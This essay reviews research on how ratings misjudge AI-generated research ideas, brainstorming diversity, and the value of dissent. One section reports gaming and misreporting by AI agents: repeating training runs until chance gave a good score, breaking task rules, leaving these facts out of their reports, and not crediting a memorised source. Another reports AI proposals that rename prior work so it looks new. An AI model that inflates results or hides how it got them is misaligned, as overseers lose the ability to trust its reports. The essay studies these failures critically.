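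The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with an idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The AI proposals were also about 30% longer, which may have helped them, since people tend to trust longer answers.

### Forty-three researchers do the work

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ones. Each researcher named preferred topics and received a random idea from them, without learning whether a person or an AI had written it. They had three months and spent an average of 103 hours each. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Each then wrote a short paper, and 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code.

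| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the projects, reviewers scored how effective they expected each method to be, and afterwards reviewers scored how effective it had been. On average, the forecasts were almost exactly right for the human ideas and nearly two points too high for the AI ideas.

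The fall in novelty ratings is more puzzling, because running an experiment doesn't change how new an idea is. Perhaps the first reviewers gave the AI ideas credit for sounding new. The proposal template had no section for related work, whereas a research paper normally has to explain how its method differs from earlier ones.

Careless work on the AI ideas doesn't seem to explain the drop. People spent less time carrying them out (94 hours, compared with 113 for the human ideas), but reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and nearly the same score for faithfulness to the original idea.

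### How firm the result is

The AI ideas finished below the human ones on all four measures, but none of these final differences is statistically significant when each idea counts once. The difference between how far the AI and human scores dropped is significant on all four, because it is much larger than the difference in final scores.

On effectiveness, the AI ideas started 1.17 points ahead and finished 0.66 behind. The difference in drops is the sum of these, 1.83 points, because the AI ideas lost their whole lead and then fell behind. The published p-values imply a standard error of roughly half a point for both the final gap and the difference in drops. The final gap is therefore little more than one standard error and could easily be chance, while the difference in drops is more than three standard errors.

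Another reason Si and colleagues give is that comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes differences in quality between ideas. This probably helped less than it sounds, because an idea's scores before and after the project were usually only weakly related.

When each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, the human ideas score significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall score, but not on novelty. However, each project received four or five reviews, which aren't independent, so this test overstates the evidence. The study gives strong evidence that the first reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, and weaker evidence that the AI ideas were actually worse.

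Regression to the mean could also produce a drop. Very high scores usually reflect some luck, so ideas chosen for their high scores tend to do worse when scored again. If the team had carried out only the top-rated AI ideas, a drop would have been likely even if the ratings were fair. Random assignment makes this explanation much weaker, because nobody picked an idea for its ratings. The AI proposals had won a tournament, but Claude judged it, so any luck involved inflated Claude's scores rather than the human reviewers' scores.

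Random assignment doesn't rule out the explanation, since chance can still skew a small sample. The 24 AI ideas in the second study initially averaged 6.00 for effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first. The 19 human ideas initially averaged 4.83, compared with 5.1. If luck caused that whole imbalance, it could explain up to about 0.8 of the 1.83 points, leaving about 1 point unexplained. Another 23 people began a project but didn't finish, nearly all for personal reasons and only one because the idea was too vague to carry out.

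### What reviewers noticed only afterwards

The first reviewers often made their praise conditional. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Another admitted that the outcome was hard to predict and that the method might prove useless. A score doesn't record such conditions, so an idea that would be excellent if it worked could score highly even when it was unlikely to work.

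Once there were results, reviewers nearly always discussed them. They found that one AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", did little better than simply prompting a model to be empathetic. They also noticed problems that had been present in the proposals all along:

| AI idea | What a reviewer noticed after the project |
|---|---|
| Temporal Bias Decay Simulation | It did not use the same measures as earlier work |
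| Contrastive Semantic Pivot Prompting | The paper compared it only with the simplest alternatives |
| Adaptive Contextual Pruning | It needed a great deal of computing power |

Some AI proposals were also too ambitious to carry out in three months. One called for native speakers of several languages to judge a model's answers, and a first-round reviewer said this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with an AI judge to save time and money, and a second-round reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. This happened to six AI ideas and no human ones. When Si and colleagues removed those six, the AI ideas' scores still dropped significantly more than the human ideas' scores, so overambitious plans explain only a small part of the gap.

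For the AI ideas, excitement ratings before the project were negatively correlated with excitement ratings afterwards. With only 24 ideas, the correlation is uncertain, but it suggests that picking the most exciting AI proposals would have worked no better than choosing at random, and perhaps worse.

These figures come from one model, now more than two years old, and one narrow kind of research, which the team chose because it was cheap to carry out. Current models may well have better ideas, but reviewers will probably still struggle to predict how an experiment will turn out, because a better model doesn't make that easier.

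### Ideas that only look new

People can check whether an idea is novel by searching for earlier work that contains it. In the first study, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to an existing paper to show that an idea wasn't new. But the reviewers' job was to score proposals, and they spent about half an hour on each.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told 13 experts to assume that each document had copied from earlier work and to look for the source. The experts examined 50 AI-written documents: 36 new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of the Stanford system, four examples that the Stanford team had published, and ten papers by the AI Scientist, a system that automates the whole research process. They gave a score of 5 if the method matched one or two earlier papers point by point, and a 4 if it had borrowed a significant part from two or three.

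Eighteen of the 50 documents (36%) received a 4 or a 5. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed 12 of the 18 (24% of all 50). The other six remained unconfirmed because Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors. The confirmed cases included two of the four Stanford examples.

One of those two, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposed a way to measure how unsure a language model is. Every part of its method corresponded to a part of a 2023 paper, but under a different name. For example, the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph". A reviewer who didn't know the paper could easily have mistaken the unfamiliar vocabulary for an unfamiliar idea, so the rewording may have raised the novelty score as well as hiding the source.

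To filter out proposals that matched existing papers, the Stanford system searched for similar papers and asked Claude to compare each proposal with the ten closest. It discarded about 1% of proposals. To see why such filters miss so much, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the ideas in 480 real papers and tested whether AI models could detect the copying. The hard part was evidently finding the right paper to compare. When the models received both the proposal and its source, they recognised the match about 89% of the time. When they had to find the source with a search tool, Claude succeeded 51% of the time and GPT-4o 69%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 proposals it received.

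Experts who expect to find copying may see it too readily. In four cases, the people who wrote the earlier paper lowered the similarity score by two points or more, though the confirmed figures account for this. A larger limitation is that the experts didn't search for the sources of human proposals in the same way. Researchers also reinvent existing methods without knowing it, so the 24% doesn't establish that AI systems do this more often. It does show that a proposal can look new to experts and still closely resemble published work.

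### AI judges of novelty

Expert reviews are slow, so many developers now have an AI model judge whether an idea is new. In the 2024 study, the best AI judge agreed with the human reviewers 53.3% of the time, slightly less often than the reviewers agreed with one another. More recent AI judges also have serious problems.

The research institute Ai2 tested how well six models from OpenAI and Anthropic judge novelty, using AI-generated ideas and ideas from papers whose originality reviewers had praised or disputed. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that changing a few words in the prompt could shift a model's accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. The full paper, *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), reports that when models compared pairs of ideas, changes such as telling the model that reviewers had found one of the two novel reversed its verdict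 on more than half of the pairs. Letting the models search the literature or reason for longer did not reliably help.

The researchers assumed that the AI-generated ideas were less novel than the human ones, without checking every idea. An expert who reviewed 30 of the pairs preferred the human idea each time and found none of the AI ideas novel. The strongest AI judge had got most of these pairs wrong, so it had often favoured an idea that the expert did not consider novel.

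Research questions show a similar split. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, compared questions written by AI models with questions pursued in real papers. AI judges rated the AI questions highly novel and favoured them even more strongly in direct comparisons, but experts in the field preferred the questions from the papers.

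Better wording alone can also mislead a judge. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, used 26 pairs, each containing an idea that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite of it. A judge that read only the text rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs.

These weaknesses would matter more if developers used such a judge as a reward. A model trained to score well with it could learn to rename old methods rather than find new ones. Si and colleagues suggest training a reward model on the outcomes of past projects instead. That reward model would still be a proxy, but it would be trained on whether ideas had worked.

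### The enzyme system that two groups found

A literature search can't reveal overlap with unpublished work, as a dispute in autumn 2026 illustrates. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presented a result from the company's new biology laboratory. Scientists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that they later turned into a gene-editing tool, as an odd repeating pattern in DNA. Anthropic said that Claude had found an enzyme system with similar repeats, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

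*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. The agents identified 3,500 candidate systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).

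Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told reporters that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought a likelier explanation was that people had guided the search more than the announcement suggested. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times.

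Both accounts could be largely true. Scientists often reach the same result separately, especially when they search the same public databases. If that happened here, the Copenhagen work makes the finding more credible but less novel. Outsiders can't see the instructions Anthropic's scientists gave the agents, so they can't judge how much of the discovery was Claude's.

The dispute is about who found the system first and how, not whether it is important. In early October nobody knew what the system did. CRISPR became valuable because scientists worked out what its repeats do, and they still have to do the same for the new system.

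### AI systems that report on their own experiments

Current AI agents can run experiments as well as propose them, so a reader may depend on the same system for the idea, the result and the description of both.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had to invent an AI training method that would beat a strong existing one, using 3,000 hours of specialised chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with one from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

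Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains that came from breaking the task's rules.

The models' own reports gave a better impression. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. If a useless method's score varies by about 1 point from run to run, the best of five runs will on average look about 1.2 points better than the method really is. Both models recognised in their reasoning that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its report.

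Both reports also described the new mechanisms in detail and barely acknowledged the existing methods behind them. The new mechanisms did very little. Most of the reports' content was literally true. A reader who rated them for novelty would have had no reason to suspect a problem, and Epoch AI's staff found it only by going through the experiments and the models' reasoning.

Newer models did better, partly because they had already learned the answer. GPT-6 Astra got the best score with a method based on part of the human one, which it had probably memorised in training, and it didn't mention the source. Gupta and Pruthi found the same kind of hidden overlap, but here the researchers knew which paper to compare the method with.

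In another test, the agents were more honest but no more successful. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and $3,000 of model usage. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

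The paper that scored 2 would have seemed promising on originality alone, for which it received 3 out of 4, its best mark on any quality. But its reviewer thought that the agent had picked its experiments badly and that the conclusions looked like afterthoughts.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. The agents began with attractive claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. But those experiments were small and weak, and the agents presented the failures as findings. One reviewer called it "a huge leap" to go from a few unsuccessful signals to the conclusion that no such signal exists.

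The agents also gave too much weight to praise. They could send drafts to several automated reviewers, and their own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. But the most lenient outside reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports.

The difference in honesty may come from the tasks, though with so few runs this is only a guess. Epoch AI's models had to beat a number, and repeated runs could raise their score, while these agents had to answer a question and satisfy a critical review. The human graders had also answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI system had written the papers, which may have made them harsher.

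These results may not hold for long. The evaluation organisation METR reports that models are rapidly getting better at AI research and development, and that their abilities in this area are becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a computer can check an AI system's work without relying on anyone's opinion of it. Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, which he found with Claude. The hypothesis is a famous conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the proof was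 released as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

Lean's checker accepts a step only if it follows from definitions, axioms and earlier steps according to fixed rules. If one step fails, the whole proof fails. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks confirmed both the original proof and a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November.

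No reviewer could have read 17 million lines, and a panel would probably have given the proof the lowest mark for clarity, but this had no effect on the verdict. In the selection arithmetic, a reliable checker accepts no false proofs, so *r* is 0 and so is the false share among the winners, whatever it was at the start. A model can therefore make thousands of wrong attempts without misleading anyone. The Stanford system also produced thousands of candidates, but it chose among them using a judge that was wrong about real papers more than a quarter of the time.

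People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, since a computer could correctly check a proof of something else. They also decide which problems deserve the effort, and it is right for them to consider how interesting a problem is, because the computer's check doesn't distinguish a dull theorem from a famous one.

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, and the closest substitute is doing the experiment. In the Stanford studies, a review of a proposal cost $25, while carrying out one idea cost about $2,700 in pay alone, at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus. Ratings can help researchers decide which ideas to try first, as long as somebody also tries a random sample of the others to find out whether better ideas received low ratings.

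## Brainstorming: better single ideas, fewer different ones

Most of the short ideas from the AI system in the Stanford studies were repeats, but the scores couldn't show this because reviewers judged each proposal separately. Brainstorming studies usually score ideas the same way. Raters who don't know where an idea came from judge how original and useful it is, and researchers combine these judgements into a creativity score.

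Idea diversity, the number of different ideas in a set, needs a separate measure that compares ideas across people. Researchers can sort the ideas into concepts and count them, or have software turn each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate how similar the embeddings are. Without such a measure, raters could give nine colleagues high marks for creativity without noticing that all nine suggested the same good idea and their manager has only one to develop.

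### Nine castles with the same name

In 2024 Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung reported experiments in which people came up with ideas using ChatGPT, Google or no help. The tasks were everyday ones, such as choosing a gift or finding a new use for an unwanted object. According to Rice University's *ChatGPT could help people with creativity in everyday tasks, study says*, both ordinary people and business experts rated the ChatGPT users' ideas as more creative. Lee and Chung described the ideas as "incrementally new rather than radically new".

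Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result from the original data in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*, with advantages for ChatGPT ranging from 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations. They also found that ChatGPT users who spent longer on their answers did not score higher. Time is a rough measure of effort, but this suggests that people's own editing added little. If people submit more or less what ChatGPT wrote, their ideas can differ only as much as ChatGPT's answers do.

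Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch (2025) reanalyzed the same data, comparing the ideas with one another. In one task, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Only 6% of the ChatGPT users' ideas were unique, compared with 100% of those from people without AI, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. Nine people working separately named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

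The toy task was an extreme case of a common pattern. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, a summary from the researchers' own institute, reports that ideas produced with ChatGPT were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons. One experiment showed no clear drop, perhaps because the task left little room for variety. The researchers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Axios' *Study* (2025), GPT-4's ideas were more varied than GPT-3.5's but still much less varied than people's.

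Meincke explained that a model repeatedly given the same prompt draws its answers from the same distribution, so the most likely ideas recur. People made this worse by typing similar prompts. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), an online experiment by Doshi and Hauser, found a similar effect in fiction. Readers rated stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from an AI model, but those stories were also more alike.

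Whether the repetition matters depends on what the ideas are for. Lee and Chung designed their tasks to test individual creativity, and someone choosing a birthday present loses nothing if a stranger chooses the same one. But a company that asks ten employees for product ideas has fewer to choose from if they suggest the same ones.

### When only the best idea counts

Suppose the company will develop only one of the ten ideas. Its result then depends on the best one, and a higher average helps only if it makes the best idea better. If the ideas' values are independent and normally distributed, the best of 10 is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 3 about 0.85.

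Now suppose an AI advisor improves every idea by 0.5 standard deviations, but the ten employees who use it come up with only 3 distinct ideas between them. The best of these is on average 0.85 + 0.5 = 1.35 standard deviations above the unaided mean, so the company ends up with a worse product than it would have had without AI. Raters who scored all ten ideas separately would still report an improvement.

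The outcome depends on how much the advisor improves each idea and how many distinct ideas remain:

| Distinct ideas out of ten | Best idea, advisor adds 0.5 | Best idea, advisor adds 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.06 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 1.85 |
| 4 | 1.53 | 2.03 |
| 5 | 1.66 | 2.16 |
| 10 | 2.04 | 2.54 |

Any figure above 1.54 means the company does better than it would with ten unaided ideas. That takes five distinct ideas with an improvement of 0.5, but only two with an improvement of 1.0. The calculation assumes that the advisor doesn't change how much the distinct ideas vary in quality, that repeating an idea doesn't make it better, and that the company can recognise the best one.

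Real data suggest that the improvement can be large. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 ideas written by students in 2021 with 200 from GPT-4. Each idea was for a product for college students that would sell for $50 or less, and college-age Americans rated how likely they would be to buy it. GPT-4 wrote 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas, and the students wrote the other five. If both sets of ratings follow normal distributions with the same spread, those counts imply that GPT-4's ideas were on average about one standard deviation better. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five student ideas, but with an advantage that large, GPT-4 could repeat itself a great deal and still outperform the students.

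GPT-4's ideas were more alike than the students'. The average similarity between two ideas was 0.41 to 0.43 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for the students, on a scale where 1 means as close as possible in meaning. Another group of raters also found GPT-4's ideas slightly less novel. A panel scoring novelty would therefore have preferred the students' ideas, even though GPT-4's did better on willingness to buy, which was almost unrelated to perceived novelty (a correlation of −0.08). Much of the students' extra variety may also have had little value, because the ideas least like anything GPT-4 had written tended to attract fewer buyers.

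Better writing doesn't explain GPT-4's lead. When the researchers had the model rewrite the students' ideas in its own style, willingness to buy rose by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

The weakest assumption is that a company can recognise its best idea. If it chooses by ratings that correlate at only 0.5 with the ideas' real value, it gets half the benefit of having more ideas to choose from. Ten unaided ideas then yield 0.77, while the three improved ones yield 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.92, so the company does better with the advisor after all. The two options are equal at a correlation of about 0.72. In the rewriting test, different people rated the original and rewritten versions of each idea, and their ratings correlated at 0.53. If rewriting leaves an idea's appeal unchanged, one set of ratings correlates at about 0.73 with that appeal. The correlation with actual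 sales is probably lower, which makes variety less valuable than the simple calculation implies.

### Experiments in which AI increased diversity

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) found that AI made people's ideas more varied. The researchers asked 844 volunteers from 48 countries for creative uses for everyday objects such as a tyre or a shoe. Before answering, each person ranked some examples by creativity. In the control group, all the examples came from earlier participants. In the other groups, ChatGPT had written a few or many of them.

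People who saw many AI examples produced a more diverse set of ideas than the control group, whether or not the examples carried an AI label. Their individual ideas were no more or less creative, according to a model trained to imitate human ratings. Seeing only a few AI examples had little or no effect on diversity.

The control group helps explain why this result differs from the toy experiment's. Each participant saw the ideas of the people just before them, and over time the control group's ideas became more alike. ChatGPT's examples brought in ideas from outside the group and seem to have interrupted this convergence. In Lee and Chung's experiments, the unaided participants worked separately, so they had no one to imitate. Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants also couldn't ask ChatGPT for an answer within the task, so they had to write their own after seeing its examples. The experiment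 had no group that worked without examples, so it can't show whether seeing AI ideas produces more variety than thinking alone.

Better prompts can also increase diversity. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *Examining and Addressing Barriers to Diversity in LLM-Generated Ideas*, collected ten ideas for fitness products from each person and from each of many separate GPT-4o sessions. They sorted every idea by the kind of fitness it concerned, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, which allows 810 combinations. They then compared 830 ideas from each source:

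| Source | Different combinations |
|---|---|
| People | 197 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 83 |
| GPT-4o, told to list short titles and revise them to be more different | 152 |
| GPT-4o, given a different persona in each session | 193 |
| GPT-4o, both methods | 248 |

The personas were ordinary people, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. They worked better than personas of famous fitness entrepreneurs, perhaps because the entrepreneurs had too much in common. Asking people to revise their own lists in the same way did not make their ideas more diverse.

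Within a single session, GPT-4o's ten ideas were about as varied as one person's. The lack of variety appeared only when the researchers compared sessions. Someone who asks a chatbot for ten ideas sees a reasonably varied list and can't tell that thousands of other people have received much the same one.

Terwiesch and colleagues found the same weakness with a different measure, on which higher scores mean more diversity. The students' ideas scored 0.77. GPT-4o scored 0.68 when it wrote long lists of ideas, but only 0.45 when each idea came from a new session, the setup closest to many people asking the same question independently. Giving it random personas raised the score to 0.76, as did combining ideas from four companies' models. Repeatedly telling it to make its ideas bolder lowered the score to 0.58, partly because it kept adding scents to the products.

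These results show that low diversity isn't a fixed property of AI models. But the researchers got the extra variety by giving each session a different starting point, so people who type the same plain question won't get it. Deng and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write the ideas and to sort them, and did not have anyone rate their quality.

### When a team gets its AI ideas

In a group, an advisor can help by giving people more ideas to choose from. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Too Late to Prune* with 148 teams of three students. Each team designed products that combined two everyday objects, such as a backpack and a pet accessory. They spent 15 minutes looking for ideas, 15 minutes choosing and developing the best ones, and 10 minutes on a final review. Some teams could use an AI assistant only while looking for ideas, and others only while choosing and developing them.

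Four industry experts gave the early-access teams an average creativity score of 4.88, compared with 4.52 for the late-access teams and 4.39 for teams without AI. The difference between the late-access teams and those without AI could easily be due to chance. Teams with access throughout did about as well as those with early access only.

Early access increased the average number of distinct ideas at the end of the search from about 4 to about 20, even though the teams wrote down fewer of their own (1.3 instead of 3.9). The teams then cut their ideas down to fewer than three proposals. In the simple model above, the best of 4 ideas is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it.

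The late-access teams had only about 4 ideas when they started choosing, then used the assistant to find more. They submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, with no detectable gain in average quality. Huang and colleagues argue that teams keep late ideas without comparing them properly, because little time remains and they expect some credit for each proposal. The teams had heard that quantity would count a little. The assistant had instructions to generate ideas in the first stage and refine them in the second, so timing wasn't the only difference.

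A bonus of only 0.1 points per proposal would have put the late-access teams ahead of those without AI, which could have hidden the problem. Scores from a panel of ten AI judges also reflected the benefit of having an assistant but not the harm of getting it late. The human experts' scores are an imperfect standard too, because the experts agreed with one another only modestly.

### What the ratings leave out

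Diversity is also a proxy metric, and nonsense can score well on it, because ten garbled answers can differ from one another more than ten sensible ones. Raising a setting called temperature makes a model's output more random. Terwiesch and colleagues found that values above 1 increased diversity but lowered quality, and when Deng and colleagues tried a value of 2, the model produced mostly garbled text.

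Creativity ratings exclude obvious nonsense, but they don't test whether an idea would work. Huang and colleagues' experts scored each proposal's appropriateness from its description, and Terwiesch and colleagues' raters said whether they would buy a product that nobody had built. To give a made-up example, plenty of students would want to buy a $40 water bottle that chills a drink in one minute without ice or power, and its appeal comes from the false premise that such a bottle is possible.

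Choosing the highest-rated idea makes this kind of error more likely. Suppose one of ten ideas can't work but sounds so promising that raters score it, on average, 1.5 standard deviations above the others. It will come first about half the time, while each workable idea has about a 1 in 18 chance, so *r* for winning is about 9. The brainstorming studies don't provide the real figure because they didn't check which ideas were feasible. But the AI research proposals lost their lead once people carried them out, which is a reason to expect some overrating.

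Terwiesch and colleagues point out that an idea can't have negative value, because a company can always discard a bad one. This is why brainstorming can tolerate many mistakes. But that argument holds only if somebody finds an idea's flaw before the company pays to develop it, so an engineer should look at the top few ideas before anyone picks a winner.

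## Wrong answers and opposing arguments that improve a decision

A bad product idea that a company later discards may still do some good if it makes people think harder about the other ideas. This is the best argument for valuing discussion. The selection arithmetic counts every false answer that wins attention as a loss, but a false answer can lead the person who hears it to a true one. Psychologists have studied this effect in human groups for decades, and AI researchers have begun to test it with models. The studies that support it counted the options people went on to consider, or checked whether the listener ended up with the right answer, rather than measuring how much people talked.

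### One dissenter in a group

In one of her experiments in the 1980s, Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, showed participants something blue while either a majority or a minority of their group called it green. Participants then wrote down what the words "blue" and "green" brought to mind. Those who had heard the minority gave more associations, and more original ones, than those who had heard the majority. The minority was plainly wrong about the colour, so the benefit can't have come from adopting its view.

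Another of Nemeth's experiments used a problem with right and wrong solutions. Participants adopted a majority's exact answer more often than a minority's. But those who heard a minority found more solutions that nobody had suggested to them, and these tended to be correct. Nemeth's explanation is that people concentrate on a majority's position and often accept it without much thought, while a persistent minority makes them look at more sides of the question and re-examine their premises.

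In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says a majority's power lies in its unanimity. One challenger is therefore enough to free the others to think for themselves, even if the challenger is wrong.

In *Minority influence and optimal problem-solving*, Martin and Hewstone report results that went against Nemeth's theory. They gave people a problem with one of three solutions, then asked them to solve a second problem with a similar structure. Participants could reuse the first solution as an analogy, so the task depended less on finding something new. Dissent may help less with problems of that kind.

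The number of options is also an imperfect score because, as the brainstorming studies showed, a longer list can contain more bad ideas. Stronger evidence comes from decisions with a known best answer. Suppose three friends are choosing a flat. All of them know two advantages of flat A and one of flat C. Flat B has three advantages, but each friend knows only a different one, so each has more reasons to choose A than B. If they all start out preferring A, they may sign the lease without sharing what they know. If one of them argues for C, the others have to explain what they like about the alternatives, and B's advantages may come out.

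Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, gave groups of three a hiring decision built this way. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began with a disagreement did significantly better, even when every member preferred a wrong candidate, and better still when one member preferred the best one.

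### Sincere dissent and assigned dissent

A group without a dissenter can appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the prevailing view because the role requires it. Nemeth tested whether this works as well as real disagreement.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered a compensation case with three other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. The third either also agreed or argued for a high figure. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, while others learned that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. The dissenter made the same arguments either way. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

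The devil's advocate mainly led people to find more support for the view they already held instead of considering others. The two dissenters would have received the same score if judged on the text of their arguments, because the difference lay in what listeners believed about the speaker.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then measured the number and quality of the solutions participants produced, and varied what they knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissent did better than every version of the devil's advocate. Nemeth suggests that people can't really argue with somebody who is pretending.

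Role-playing can still help in some cases. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) examined groups of three dividing money between two options over several rounds. Groups often persist with a losing choice or put more money into it. Groups that combined a devil's advocate with members who already disagreed did this less. An assigned critic may therefore work best when there is some real disagreement to bring out.

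### AI as the challenger

Advait Sarkar has argued that AI should challenge its users instead of just obeying them. The advisor would act as a provocateur, pointing out weak reasoning, raising counterarguments and suggesting alternatives, so that the user has to think about the work before accepting it. Such an advisor would probably score badly on the approval measures where sycophantic chatbots scored so highly.

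Nemeth's results suggest that users may dismiss an AI system that has been prompted to object, because it is acting as a devil's advocate. But the system can answer follow-up questions, so users can at least argue with it.

Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues tested AI devil's advocates in a randomised experiment in 2024. Groups made decisions using recommendations from an AI model, and in some groups a language model challenged either the recommendation or the majority opinion. Some versions of this devil's advocate could converse with the group. The researchers measured whether groups followed good recommendations and rejected bad ones. There were signs that groups did this better when the devil's advocate challenged the recommendation. The devil's advocate usually didn't make the task feel much more laborious, and people thought the conversational versions were better.

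The researchers described this as evidence of potential, which is weaker than a firm effect. But appropriate reliance was a suitable score, because a devil's advocate that persuaded every group to reject every recommendation would have done badly on it despite provoking plenty of discussion.

### Trajectory value

Experiments on human groups usually compare averages, so they can't show whether one particular wrong remark helped. With AI models, researchers can replay the same discussion many times with and without the remark. *Wrong but Useful* (Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,000 math and science problems.

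For each problem, five AI agents each wrote a message without seeing one another's work. Each message gave an answer, followed by a few lines of reasoning. Another agent, the integrator, read all five and worked out its own answer. It was told that the proposed answers might be wrong and that it should check the reasoning.

Yang and colleagues define the trajectory value of message *mᵢ* as

τᵢ = E[*Y*(*P*)] − E[*Y*(*P* without *mᵢ*)]

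*P* is the set of five messages. *Y* is 1 if the integrator answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. E is the average over repeated runs, which are needed because a model can give different answers to the same input. A positive value means the integrator is right more often when the message is present.

Trajectory value differs from belief shift, the reward in the courtroom experiments, because a message gets no credit for moving the integrator toward a wrong answer. It also depends on the setting. The same text might help one reader and confuse another, or become useless when a better message is available.

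### The rolling mill

In one problem, the task was to calculate how much thinner rolls 450 mm in diameter could make a slab 250 mm thick if they gripped it at an angle of 10 degrees. Answers from 6.60 to 7.40 mm counted as correct. The five messages contained the answers 3.45, 17.45, 1.73, 11.03 and 39.67 mm, all wrong.

The message that proposed 1.73 mm also contained a formula for the maximum reduction:

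Δ*h* = *R* tan²α

The rolls have a radius *R* of 225 mm, and the angle α is 10 degrees, which gives 225 × 0.0311, or about 7.00 mm. The sender had written down a formula that leads to an accepted answer but had given a different number. Yang and colleagues then ran the integrator on three versions of the set:

| Messages the integrator read | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All five | 13 of 40 (32.5%) |
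| All except the one proposing 1.73 mm | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| All except the one proposing 39.67 mm | 19 of 20 (95%) |

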